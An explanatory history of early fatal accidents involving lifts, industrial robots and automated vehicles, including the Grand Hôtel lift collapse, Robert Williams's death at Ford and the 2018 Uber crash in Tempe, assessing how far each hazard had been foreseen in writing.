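Falling was still the greater danger in these cases, and Gray credits gates and enclosures with greatly reducing the accidents from jumping on and off. But people changed their behaviour around the guards. They treated a hatch as a floor and a gate as a railing to lean on, and anyone listing the ways to fall down a shaft had no reason to think of these uses.

### The Grand Hôtel

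Hotel lifts had a different weakness, the counterweight that made them cheaper to run. In June 1865 the lift at the Grosvenor Hotel in London was carrying six people when a shaft in its winding machinery broke. The counterweight slowed the car's fall but shot upwards, smashed the iron beams at the top and came down through the car with the pieces. Two men died. Elevator World's *The Passenger Lift’s First Decade (Part One)* reports that the engineer who examined the wreck for the coroner thought the fall alone might not have been very serious.

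In April 1862, two months after the hotel opened, a newspaper urged the directors to find a way to stop the cage falling if the machinery failed. The builder still called the accident "certainly quite unlooked for". The warning scores a 2 because the writer foresaw the fall but not the counterweight's role. After the accident, the jury asked for the weight to be secured in a box, according to the inquest report in Grace's Guide's *Grosvenor Hotel, London*.

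Elevator World's *The Passenger Lift’s First Decade, Part Two* describes a different type of lift that the hotel had by 1869. The car stood on a long iron column, or ram, which water pushed up out of a cylinder sunk in the ground. The lift had no hoisting rope to break, so it seemed to remove the danger of falling. Vogel, in *Elevator Systems of the Eiffel Tower, 1889*, calls it the safest type then known and says that Europeans distrusted any car that hung from a cable.

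Even so, builders often hung a counterweight from the top of the shaft, with a chain running over a wheel to the roof of the car. It saved water by balancing most of the weight. Elevator World's *On Hydraulic Lifts* describes a second advantage in an 1864 design for a hotel in Brighton, where the chain could offset the ram's loss of buoyancy as it rose out of the water. For every foot the car climbs, a foot of chain passes from the car's side of the wheel to the counterweight's side, which shifts the balance by twice the weight of that foot of chain. If the chain is the right weight, this shift cancels the ram's added weight.

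The Grand Hôtel in Paris had a lift of this kind, designed by Léon Edoux. On 24 February 1878, it had just started down from the second floor when the joint between the car and the ram broke. The ram dropped, and the counterweights pulled the car to the top of the shaft. It crashed into the structure there, the chains broke, and the car fell to the bottom. All three people on board died.

Suppose the car weighed 1 ton, the ram 1.5 tons and the counterweights 2 tons. In normal use the car and ram are together half a ton heavier than the counterweights, so they sink gently when the operator lets water out. Without the ram, the counterweights are a ton heavier than the car. The car then accelerates upwards at (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or a third, of the rate of free fall, and after 50 feet it is moving at about 22 miles an hour.

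The ram also stopped a lift of this type from rising too high, because the ram could go up only as far as its cylinder allowed. When one joint failed, the car therefore lost both its support and its upper limit, much as the Wrights' aeroplane had lost both power and steering when one blade cracked. An Otis catch would not have stopped the car from rising, because the chains were still tight. It might have held the car after the chains broke, if it still worked after the crash, but the lift had no safety devices.

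One victim was Baroness Schack, whose husband had his hands full of packages and took the stairs. The Globe's *Shocking Accident at Paris*, a New Zealand reprint of a London newspaper's report, says that the other two were servants who looked after the lifts. It reports that the bodies had hardly a mark on them and that a doctor blamed the rapid passage through the air. That explanation is not believable, so it remains unclear whether the crash at the top or the fall killed them.

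The accident scores 1. Earlier warnings about cars falling or running past the top landing concerned lifts wound up by machinery, and the ram was supposed to prevent both. A note by Edoux or a rival about the joint coming apart would raise the score to 2, or to 3 if it also mentioned the pull of the counterweights.

According to Elevator World's *Safety Appliances for Lifts*, a young engineer named Herbert Umney told a London audience in 1895 that the Paris accident had ended the practice of balancing such lifts with overhead gear. That may have been true of Britain, but Edoux himself used overhead cables to balance two cars against each other in the Eiffel Tower in 1889. British builders moved the balancing weights to a second water cylinder. In February 1895, a lift of this kind at Lloyd's Register in London was running without its balancing cylinder, which was under repair. Two pipes broke,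 the water pressure failed, and the car dropped just as an engineer named Thomas Read was stepping out. He hit his head on the edge of the landing and died. Nobody at the inquest asked whether it was safe to run the lift that way. The lift also had no safety catch, although Otis had demonstrated one 41 years earlier.

### Locks on the doors

American rules on elevator doors still differed from place to place after the First World War. Philadelphia required interlocks, but New York City did not. Many buildings relied on an ordinary latch, and when the Bureau of Standards checked several hundred doors, it found 30 per cent of the latches out of order. Interlocks were out of order less often, with 47 of 513 (9 per cent) not working in Pennsylvania outside the largest cities.

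Oakes and Dickinson also worried about the emergency switch, which let an operator move the car when an interlock failed or a fire broke out. People often left it on for weeks or months, which disabled the protection on every floor. Oakes and Dickinson preferred a spring switch that worked only while someone held it.

The Bureau did this survey for a national code it was drafting with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which had published its first elevator code in 1917. Interlock requirements became widespread after 1920, about 60 years after Betteley's patent and a century after the encyclopedia described the gates at Belper. Automatic doors then created a new danger because they could close on a passenger. In 1931, two Westinghouse engineers patented a device that used a light beam to reopen them.

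Interlocks protect people at the landings but do little for anyone working on the elevator. In 1993 two employees of the Frick Collection, a New York museum, were trying to free an elevator that had jammed in an opening in the pavement. It crushed the chief engineer against the edge of the opening while he was working on it with a steel bar. One of the two men died, according to the *Accident Report Detail* from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

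## Industrial robots: what the court record and death registers show

Robert Williams, 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On 25 January 1979 he was killed by a machine for storing and fetching parts. Like the two men at the Frick Collection, he had gone in among the machinery because it was not working properly. Guinness World Records lists him as the first human killed by a robot. His family sued the manufacturer, which then tried to recover the money from Ford, so the court opinions describe what the manufacturer said the two companies had agreed about people entering the machine.

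### The third level of the rack

The system stored castings on a rack five storeys high. One-ton carts on rubber wheels, called transfer vehicles, used mechanical arms to put the castings on the shelves and take them off. Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton, had built the system for Ford. Williams was one of its three operators.

The accounts differ on why Williams climbed into the rack. In one, the system was giving wrong readings of its stock, and someone asked him to fetch parts by hand. In the other, from the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the machine was fetching parts too slowly. In the Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Sullivan (1987) wrote only that Williams entered the third level "to investigate a malfunction", and dated the death a day later. Wrong readings fit that description better than slowness, but either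 could count as a malfunction. The reason matters because a worker who goes in to repair a machine expects to stop it first, while one who goes in to make up for its slowness has a reason to leave it running.

A transfer vehicle came up behind Williams and crushed him. The machine kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency.

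### A lockout that was off

The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a sound to warn people that it was coming. In 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded them $10 million against the Litton division. The two sides later settled for less, and Litton admitted no negligence.

Litton said it had supplied a safeguard, a lockout, and Ford had not used it. Lockout means cutting off a machine's power, or otherwise disabling it, and securing it so that nobody can start it while someone is inside. According to Litton, Ford had agreed to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, but had let Williams in with the lockout off and without sending him to Litton's training.

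The family could not sue Ford, because Michigan law replaced an employee's right to sue the employer with workers' compensation. Litton tried to recover its losses from Ford anyway, arguing that Ford's promises amounted to an implied contract to cover them. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the argument because the family had sued Litton for Litton's own fault and Ford had never expressly agreed to pay. The case against Ford ended on that point of law, so no court decided whether Ford had broken its promises.

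The family and Litton could both have been largely right, since a machine with a lockout can still lack a horn or a sensor. In that case, people's safety depended on someone remembering to set the lockout, because nothing on the vehicle would have protected them if that person forgot.

### Whether the machine was a robot

Both courts called the machine "robotic" without discussing the word, since its meaning didn't affect the case. The Robot Institute of America, a trade body, defined a robot as a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator" that could perform a variety of tasks. The transfer vehicle moved castings to and from shelves, and it isn't clear that anyone could have reprogrammed it to do anything else.

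NIOSH has given two dates for the first death involving a robot in the United States. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, which reports a NIOSH investigation of a death in July 1984, describes that death as the first documented one. The jury in the Williams case had already reached its verdict by then. Layne puts the first death in 1979, and he also counts driverless forklifts and other mobile machines.

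Two years earlier, Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues had also found no settled definition of an industrial robot in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (1982), a technical note from the Japanese Labour Ministry's safety institute. They limited their study to machines with a powerful, freely moving arm that could run by itself, and left driverless carriers for later. A cart with an arm, like the one that killed Williams, falls somewhere between the two.

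The first death may have happened in Japan, and probably did if Williams's machine was not a robot. In May 1987 the Associated Press's *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reported an official count of ten deaths in the previous nine years. That period goes back to 1978, so if one of the deaths occurred that year, it came before Williams's.

### What was on paper by January 1979

Ordinary machine guarding did not suit robots well. Kawaguchi and colleagues explained that the dangerous place on most older machines is inside, whereas a robot's arm sweeps through a wide area outside its body. A crane also moves loads through places where people work, but somebody controls it as it moves.

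Lockout doesn't depend on where the danger lies, and American foundries already had a strict version of it. The foundry standard of 1975 centred on "zero mechanical state", according to *Decoding the ANSI Z241.1-1975 Standard* (2023), an article on the website of a company that sells lockout equipment. In that state, no part of a machine can move, whether from its power supply or from leftover energy such as air pressure or a raised weight. Flat Rock was a casting plant, so its managers may well have known the rule, but it may not have covered the storage rack. EHS Today's *ASTM Committee E34 Casts Safety Standard for Foundry Operations* describes a later draft that combined three of the foundry standards. The draft's title lists sand preparation, moulding, melting, pouring and finishing, but not storage.

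Little had been written about robots themselves. CDC cites a paper that Sugimoto gave at a Tokyo symposium in 1977, in which unauthorised entry into a robot's working area accounted for 11.2 per cent of robot injuries in Japan. The figure probably comes from the same survey as a table that Kawaguchi and colleagues printed, in which 11.2 per cent of 18 incidents involved a person carelessly approaching a robot. If so, it represents two incidents, and the table classes both as near misses.

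The US National Bureau of Standards began a robot project for the Air Force in October 1978 that included tests of alarms for detecting intruders. The project ran until December 1980, so the tests may have come after Williams died and can't count as evidence of foresight.

Williams's death scores 2 on the foresight scale if Ford's promise about the lockout was in writing. The promise covers a person being in the storage area while the machine can still move, but not the reason for going in or the vehicle approaching from behind. A Litton manual that also described those details would raise the score to 3. If the promise was not written down, the Tokyo paper still justifies a 2 if the machine counts as a robot, but the score falls to 1 if it does not.

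According to Litton, someone had also acted on the danger by supplying a lockout, so the failure came after the warning. This is more likely when a first death happens in a way already listed as a hazard.

### Robots that only looked stopped

Nobody recorded whether the vehicle was standing still when Williams climbed in. In Japan, machines that seemed to have stopped were a central concern. Kawaguchi and colleagues described three accidents in which a person entered the working area of a motionless robot, which then started unexpectedly. They did not say which of the three were fatal.

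| Why the person was there | What set the robot moving |
|---|---|
| Explaining a welding robot to two colleagues | An operator pressed the start button without checking |
| Lifting a faulty part off a conveyor | Probably a limit switch, which detects when something reaches a set position |
| Correcting a fault in a shaving machine, which trims metal parts | He switched the link between the machine and the robot back on |

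A robot can be motionless for several reasons, and most of them leave it ready to move. Kawaguchi and colleagues counted seven kinds of stop. In one, the robot has finished a step and is waiting for a signal, perhaps from a conveyor, to start the next. In another, it is holding its arm in position. Even an emergency stop might not cut the power, because some robots used their motors to brake quickly.

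When a part jams, the robot waits for a signal that the next part has arrived. A worker sees that nothing is moving, steps in and clears the jam. Clearing it lets the signal through, so the arm resumes its program while the worker has his back to it. Kawaguchi and colleagues noted that even a slow arm can trap someone who doesn't see it coming.

Faults in the robots added to the danger. One car factory reported more than ten problems a year, such as unexpected starts. In a 1981 survey by a Japanese engineering magazine, three-quarters of robots averaged less than 1,000 hours between failures. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, big car makers had learned from such trouble and taken fairly thorough precautions, but they had not published what they knew. Some of the foresight was therefore unavailable to smaller firms.

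The third accident in the table may be the death of Kenji Urada, the best-known Japanese victim, at a Kawasaki factory in 1981. The institute named nobody, so the match is only a guess. Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reported the International Labour Organization's description of a mechanic "crushed to death between a robot and a processing machine" that year. In popular versions, Urada climbs over a safety fence and the robot pushes him into a grinding machine. According to the official description, which doesn't mention a fence, the fault was in the shaving machine, the robot was waiting behind the victim, and he restarted it himself. If the match is right, the death scores 2, because the Tokyo paper had covered careless entry but, as far as the later summaries show, not the restart.

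The grinding-machine story appears in an American report as one of four Japanese deaths that Altamuro described in 1983. In another of the four, a man stepped between a robot and an industrial planer and restarted the robot before he was clear, which closely resembles the shaving-machine accident. The grinding-machine and planer stories could even describe the same death, if translators turned "shaving machine" into "planer" once and "grinding machine" another time.

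### The safety pole

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes an investigation for NIOSH into the 1984 death of a 34-year-old man with 15 years' experience of die casting, in which a machine forces molten metal into a mould. The company had bought a used robot to take castings out of the machine, dip them in a tank and feed them to a press. The robot went through 27 steps in about a minute.

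Safety rails with an interlocked gate stood on two sides of the robot but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. On 21 July the man got inside, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. Colleagues had warned him not to do this, as had a training course he finished about three weeks earlier. The worker at the next machine heard the hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The back of the robot had pinned the man against a steel pole and was still pressing on his chest because its program had not finished. He died five days later.

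The company had installed the pole to stop the arm if it swung out of control, but the pole also created a place where the back of the robot could trap someone. Neither the victim nor the managers had noticed this danger. The elevator shaft gates that crushed people who leaned over them were a similar mistake.

Altamuro's four cases had appeared the year before. Sanderson and colleagues found that in all five deaths the victim had gone in to fix a problem, and the robot had struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. The Michigan death therefore scores 3. A stricter grader might give it a 2 because nobody had listed the pole, but a pole is just another fixed object that a robot can crush someone against.

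Sanderson and colleagues thought the man's own behaviour might have been the major factor. CDC suggested that he had become overconfident around the robot, which he had nicknamed "Robby". This is similar to the automation complacency that investigators later found in drivers. But some of the report's recommendations could have protected him whatever he was thinking, including a complete fence instead of rails, no safety poles, and software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. The company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence.

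### Rules for robots

Japan changed its safety ordinance in 1983 to class some robot work as "dangerous or harmful", according to *Labor Law*, a Japanese law review's survey of that year's changes. In the United States, NIOSH issued an alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), five months after the Michigan accident. The robot industry's safety standard, R15.06, followed in 1986, seven years after Williams died. OSHA (1987) told its staff they could use the standard to evaluate workplaces.

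Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, report that the standard's 1999 edition introduced a structured way of assessing hazards and that the 2012 edition brought it into line with the international standard, ISO 10218. The first version of ISO 10218, *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), covered only robots of that type, though it stated that its principles might be useful for others. Industrial mobile robots, the group closest to Williams's transfer vehicle, now have a separate American standard, R15.08.

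### Forty-one deaths

Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a national register that combines death certificates, news reports, government investigations and other sources. The register had no separate code for robots, so he searched the short description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017.

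In 32 of the deaths, the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power. Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in 24. Seventeen descriptions gave the type of maintenance, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault, tasks that bring a worker into a machine that is supposed to be running.

Layne did not publish how many of the 41 deaths involved both maintenance and a robot moving under its own power, but the totals imply at least 15 (32 + 24 − 41) and at most 24, or 37 to 59 per cent. The true share could be higher, since some descriptions were too short to mention maintenance. The kind of accident that killed Williams was therefore still common decades after his death, and may have been the usual one.

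Maintenance appeared in 42 per cent of the descriptions up to 2004 and in 73 per cent after that. The increase could reflect better records rather than a growing problem. The register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the share that named the type of robot rose from 53 to 91 per cent between the same two periods.

The total is also uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Different definitions of a robot probably explain much of the difference. Layne also thought he had missed some deaths because he had not searched for words such as "manipulator".

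Evidence from elsewhere supports the pattern. In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents most often happened when people entered the working area for maintenance or inspection. *Safeguarding Industrial Robots* describes General Motors safety guidelines based on experience that the greatest risk comes when a jammed or misplaced part interrupts the cycle. In 2015 Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician in Ionia, Michigan, died while adjusting machinery. According to her husband's lawsuit, a malfunctioning robot crushed her head (Courthouse News, *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*).

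Layne counted 19 deaths in the first half of the study period and 22 in the second, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, though Layne had no count of American robots from which to calculate it. Suresh and colleagues found a clearer decline in injuries. They identified 1,076 robot-related claims to Ohio's state insurer between 2001 and 2020, and the yearly number fell by 51 per cent. They suggested that better standards might be one cause, but having fewer people working near the robots would also have reduced claims.

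Only one of those claims was for a death, whereas Layne found six deaths in Ohio over a longer period. The state insurer covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and some employers insure themselves. If those employers include the large car plants, where robots are most common, the insurer's claims would leave out many of the deaths.

Seven of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved mobile robots. Investigators in Washington State published a report in 2018 on a warehouse worker who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift. The forklift started up again, and its forks crushed the worker.

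## Automated vehicles: what federal investigators found

Unlike a factory robot, which can be fenced off, a self-driving car shares the road with people who have had no training and may not know what it is. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour. Software was driving it, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

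The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the Tempe case. Lahm had to work out the order of events in Selfridge's crash from paint on a wire, but the Tempe car had recorded what its software was doing from moment to moment. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the final seconds in detail.

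### Who was driving

The first death in a car using driver assistance may have been in a crash at Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. An earlier death may have gone unnoticed, because the outside of a wreck doesn't show whether the car or the driver was steering.

Herzberg's death is the candidate for the first death from an automated driving system. Uber's software did all the driving, including turns and lane changes, on routes the company had mapped in advance. But the operator still had to watch the road continuously, so her job was much like that of someone using driver assistance.

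A stricter definition would require a car with no human driver. NBC Bay Area called a multi-car collision in San Francisco in early 2025 the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, but a human driver had run into the driverless car from behind.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Uber had not given the software any usual behaviour for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

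Whenever an object changed class, the software discarded its earlier positions and started again. Herzberg's class kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
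| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time, and the sequence of her positions would have shown this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

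To deal with false alarms, Uber had designed the software to then hold back from braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, which also gave the operator time to take over. The software did not alert her when that second began. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written shortly before the final report, puts the alert at the start.) After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

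The second in which the software suppressed braking probably mattered less than the 4.4 seconds before it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. Police found that the car could brake on that road at 0.92 g (92 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), which would stop it from 43 miles an hour in about 68 feet if the brakes reached full force at once. But Uber limited its software to 0.71 g, which needs about 88 feet, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within both limits, braking immediately would have cut the speed of the impact only from 39 miles an hour to about 35, so the software had to predict her path earlier to save her.

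The software's failure to allow for jaywalkers does not fully explain why it didn't predict that Herzberg would cross the road. In one passage, the NTSB says the software never classed her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians anywhere, and could predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, as long as it kept classing them as pedestrians. If the second account is right, the prediction failed only because the software both had no expectation that people cross between junctions and lost the evidence that Herzberg was doing so.

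### Five safeguards

Uber's software was a prototype, and everyone involved expected it to make mistakes. Several things could have interrupted the pathway after it did.

| Safeguard | On the night | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | On all the time |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Suppressed for a second, then withheld because it could not prevent the crash | Immediate, even if it can only soften the blow |
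| The operator | Looking down at a phone that was streaming television | A camera sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds |
| A second operator | Uber had removed this post about five months earlier | Restored |
| Supervisors checking video of operators | Rare, and usually after someone reported a problem | The camera system reports lapses to a supervisor |

The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had agreed that this system couldn't run alongside Uber's self-driving system, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, slightly varying the walking speed and angle. The car missed Herzberg in 17, mostly because it slowed enough for her to get clear, and hit her at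 under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

That simulation is probably too favourable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system was designed to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 miles an hour, roughly the car's speed that night. It could slow the car by at most 28 miles an hour, which would leave an impact speed of about 15 rather than under 10, as in the simulation. An impact at 15 is still far less dangerous than one at 39. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, provided better evidence that the system could have helped. It sent the same model of car towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

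Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. By then it had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority. The conflict between the two systems had therefore been solvable, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads without solving it. The company also changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. These software changes address the faults that killed Herzberg, while the Volvo system also protects against faults that nobody has found yet. The Wrights had made the same two kinds of repair when they covered their propellers with canvas and braced the shafts.

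### The operator

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before she set off. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mile an hour speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It came on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it, around when Herzberg turned to look at the car.

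Police who returned to the road at the same time of night could see a person standing at its edge from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Investigators call this kind of lapse automation complacency, a decline in attention while monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The operator had driven the 11-mile loop 73 times with the software in control, about 800 miles in all. Putting a phone in place before the trip looks more like a decision than a lapse, and the NTSB called her longest look deliberate. But that decision is easier to make after 800 miles in which looking away has had no consequences.

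Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. It found them by reviewing video, which it seldom did, so there were probably more. Nobody seems to have looked at this operator's video before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had been rewarded for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber said this let it run more test cars. The second person had not been there mainly as a safeguard, but an operator would find it hard to watch television for half an hour beside a colleague who could report it. The tablet also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

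The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight and its lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Putting the operator first resembles the old elevator reports that blamed carelessness when a lock would have saved the victim. By law, though, the NTSB does not assign blame, and it addressed its recommendations to Uber and the authorities rather than to operators.

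### What Uber had on paper

The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limits. "Anticipated" could mean that somebody at Uber had thought of the risk or that somebody should have. The NTSB mostly argues the second, writing that people crossing between junctions "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city. Judges in negligence cases also ask whether somebody should have foreseen a risk, but that would not earn a foresight grade without something in writing.

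In their second week of training, Uber's operators drove round a closed course where motorised dummies stepped out in front of them, some at crosswalks and some jaywalking. Operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers on the road. Uber had therefore trained its operators for jaywalkers but left jaywalking out of the software they were supervising. That division of work would have been reasonable if the operators had been reliable, but Uber was dismissing some of them for using their phones.

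The city of Tempe had also anticipated that people would cross there. The wide median next to the crash site had an X-shaped strip of red brick that looked like a footpath, and the city had put up four signs there telling people to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

Researchers had studied complacency long before the car was built. Davies and Parasuraman reported in 1982, in work that the NTSB cites, that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Later studies found the same problem in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control, and a ship ran aground because of it in the 1990s. As a self-driving car's software improves, its test operator therefore has less to do and becomes worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

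In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six car makers develop better ways to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention and to alert the driver. It addressed those companies because they sold driver assistance. Uber, which was testing an automated driving system, wasn't among them, although its operators were doing the same job as the drivers at Williston and elsewhere. Uber fitted an attention monitor only after Herzberg's death.

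Tempe scores 2. All the main parts of the pathway were in writing before the crash, but in separate places: the jaywalker in the training course, the inattentive operator in the disciplinary files and the research, and the suppressed braking in Uber's own design. A memo or email from before March 2018 that connected them would raise the score to 3. On action, Uber had rules, training and cameras, but it barely used the cameras and had removed two of the other safeguards.

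Companies normally use a hazard analysis to work out how separate risks could combine, but Uber had no one to carry it out. It had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was safety. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff instead had a set of company norms, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter".

Regulators weren't asking for an analysis either. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published a list of 12 safety topics for developers, such as detecting objects, but the list was voluntary and didn't cover the ways a crash could happen. Uber submitted its first safety report eight months after the crash. Arizona's governor had signed an order on testing only 17 days before the crash. It required companies to give the state a written assurance about cars with nobody inside, but not about cars with an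 operator. For those cars, the state was in effect relying on the operator, a safeguard that research had long shown to be weak.

### Thirty-seven earlier incidents

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, passers-by vandalised stopped cars. In the other two, a test car struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle into a parked car.

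Anyone who read that list would have worried about other drivers hitting the test cars. The road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years, so there was no warning in its history either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The absence of pedestrians from the 37 incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. If one incident in 20 had been of the kind that killed Herzberg, the chance of seeing none in 37 would still be about 15 per cent (0.95³⁷).

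The list might even have misled engineers. A car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and Uber suppressed braking for one second because it feared needless violent manoeuvres. If some of the 25 rear-end crashes followed sudden stops, the delay would have made sense as a safeguard against Uber's most common accident, but it would also have weakened protection against a rarer and deadlier one. The NTSB didn't draw that connection, and testing it would require the 25 individual reports.

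Uber's disciplinary files were a better guide to the danger than its crash records. They listed 18 operators with phones and no injuries, so they would not have counted as accident data, but they described the condition that made the software's mistakes lethal. Safety managers call such events precursors. The useful precursors at Uber were failures of a safeguard, while most of the crashes showed only other drivers' mistakes.

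### The trolley problem

In the years before the Tempe crash, much of the public debate about self-driving cars was about a different kind of death, based on philosophy's long-standing trolley problem. In the original problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the brakes fail or someone steps out, and the software must choose whom to hit, perhaps sacrificing its own passenger to save a group of pedestrians.

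To choose a victim, a car's software must recognise everybody involved, predict their movements correctly, determine that a crash is unavoidable and still have enough control of the car to act on the choice. Uber's software did not recognise Herzberg as a person. It had no choice between victims, and by the time it registered an emergency, its design ruled out hard braking. The real danger was that the car misperceived an ordinary event on an almost empty road, which the dilemma leaves out because it assumes a car that perceives almost perfectly and lacks only a moral rule.

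The trolley scenario was therefore a poor forecast of how a self-driving car would first kill someone. Its defenders can answer that it was never meant as a forecast. Philosophers leave out uncertainty on purpose, so that people have to say which principle they hold, just as a physicist ignores friction. On this view, the Tempe crash doesn't refute the thought experiment.

A better defence is that Uber did face a moral choice about whom to endanger, and made it in advance. Braking for a false alarm puts the people in the car and the car behind at some risk. Failing to brake for a real person puts that person at much greater risk. Suppose that a needless emergency stop does harm *h*, a failure to brake for a real pedestrian does harm *H*, and the software judges that there is a probability *p* that the pedestrian is real. Braking does less expected harm when

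p > h / (h + H)

If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake once the probability of hitting one passes about 0.1 per cent. Uber's rule instead withheld emergency braking for one second, however strong the evidence was. A higher threshold could be justified if false alarms would have been very frequent, or if the operator would have taken over in time, but either claim has to be supported with figures, which people who had spent time on trolley problems would have been well placed to ask for.

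It's hard to show that the public debate about trolley problems did any harm. Nothing suggests that it made Uber's engineers forget about jaywalkers. The harm, if there was any, was that journalists and legislators asked developers about this vivid dilemma and not about what the car would do if it failed to recognise somebody.

### Deaths with driver assistance since Tempe

People have continued to die in cars with driver assistance. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, counts 46 special investigations by NHTSA over the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's systems. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. The feature now sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, despite its name. It can steer the car through a whole journey, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

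In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and hit a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* (Popa, 2026) attributed the crash to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. The driver had told police that the car was driving itself, but in July the NTSB reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software.

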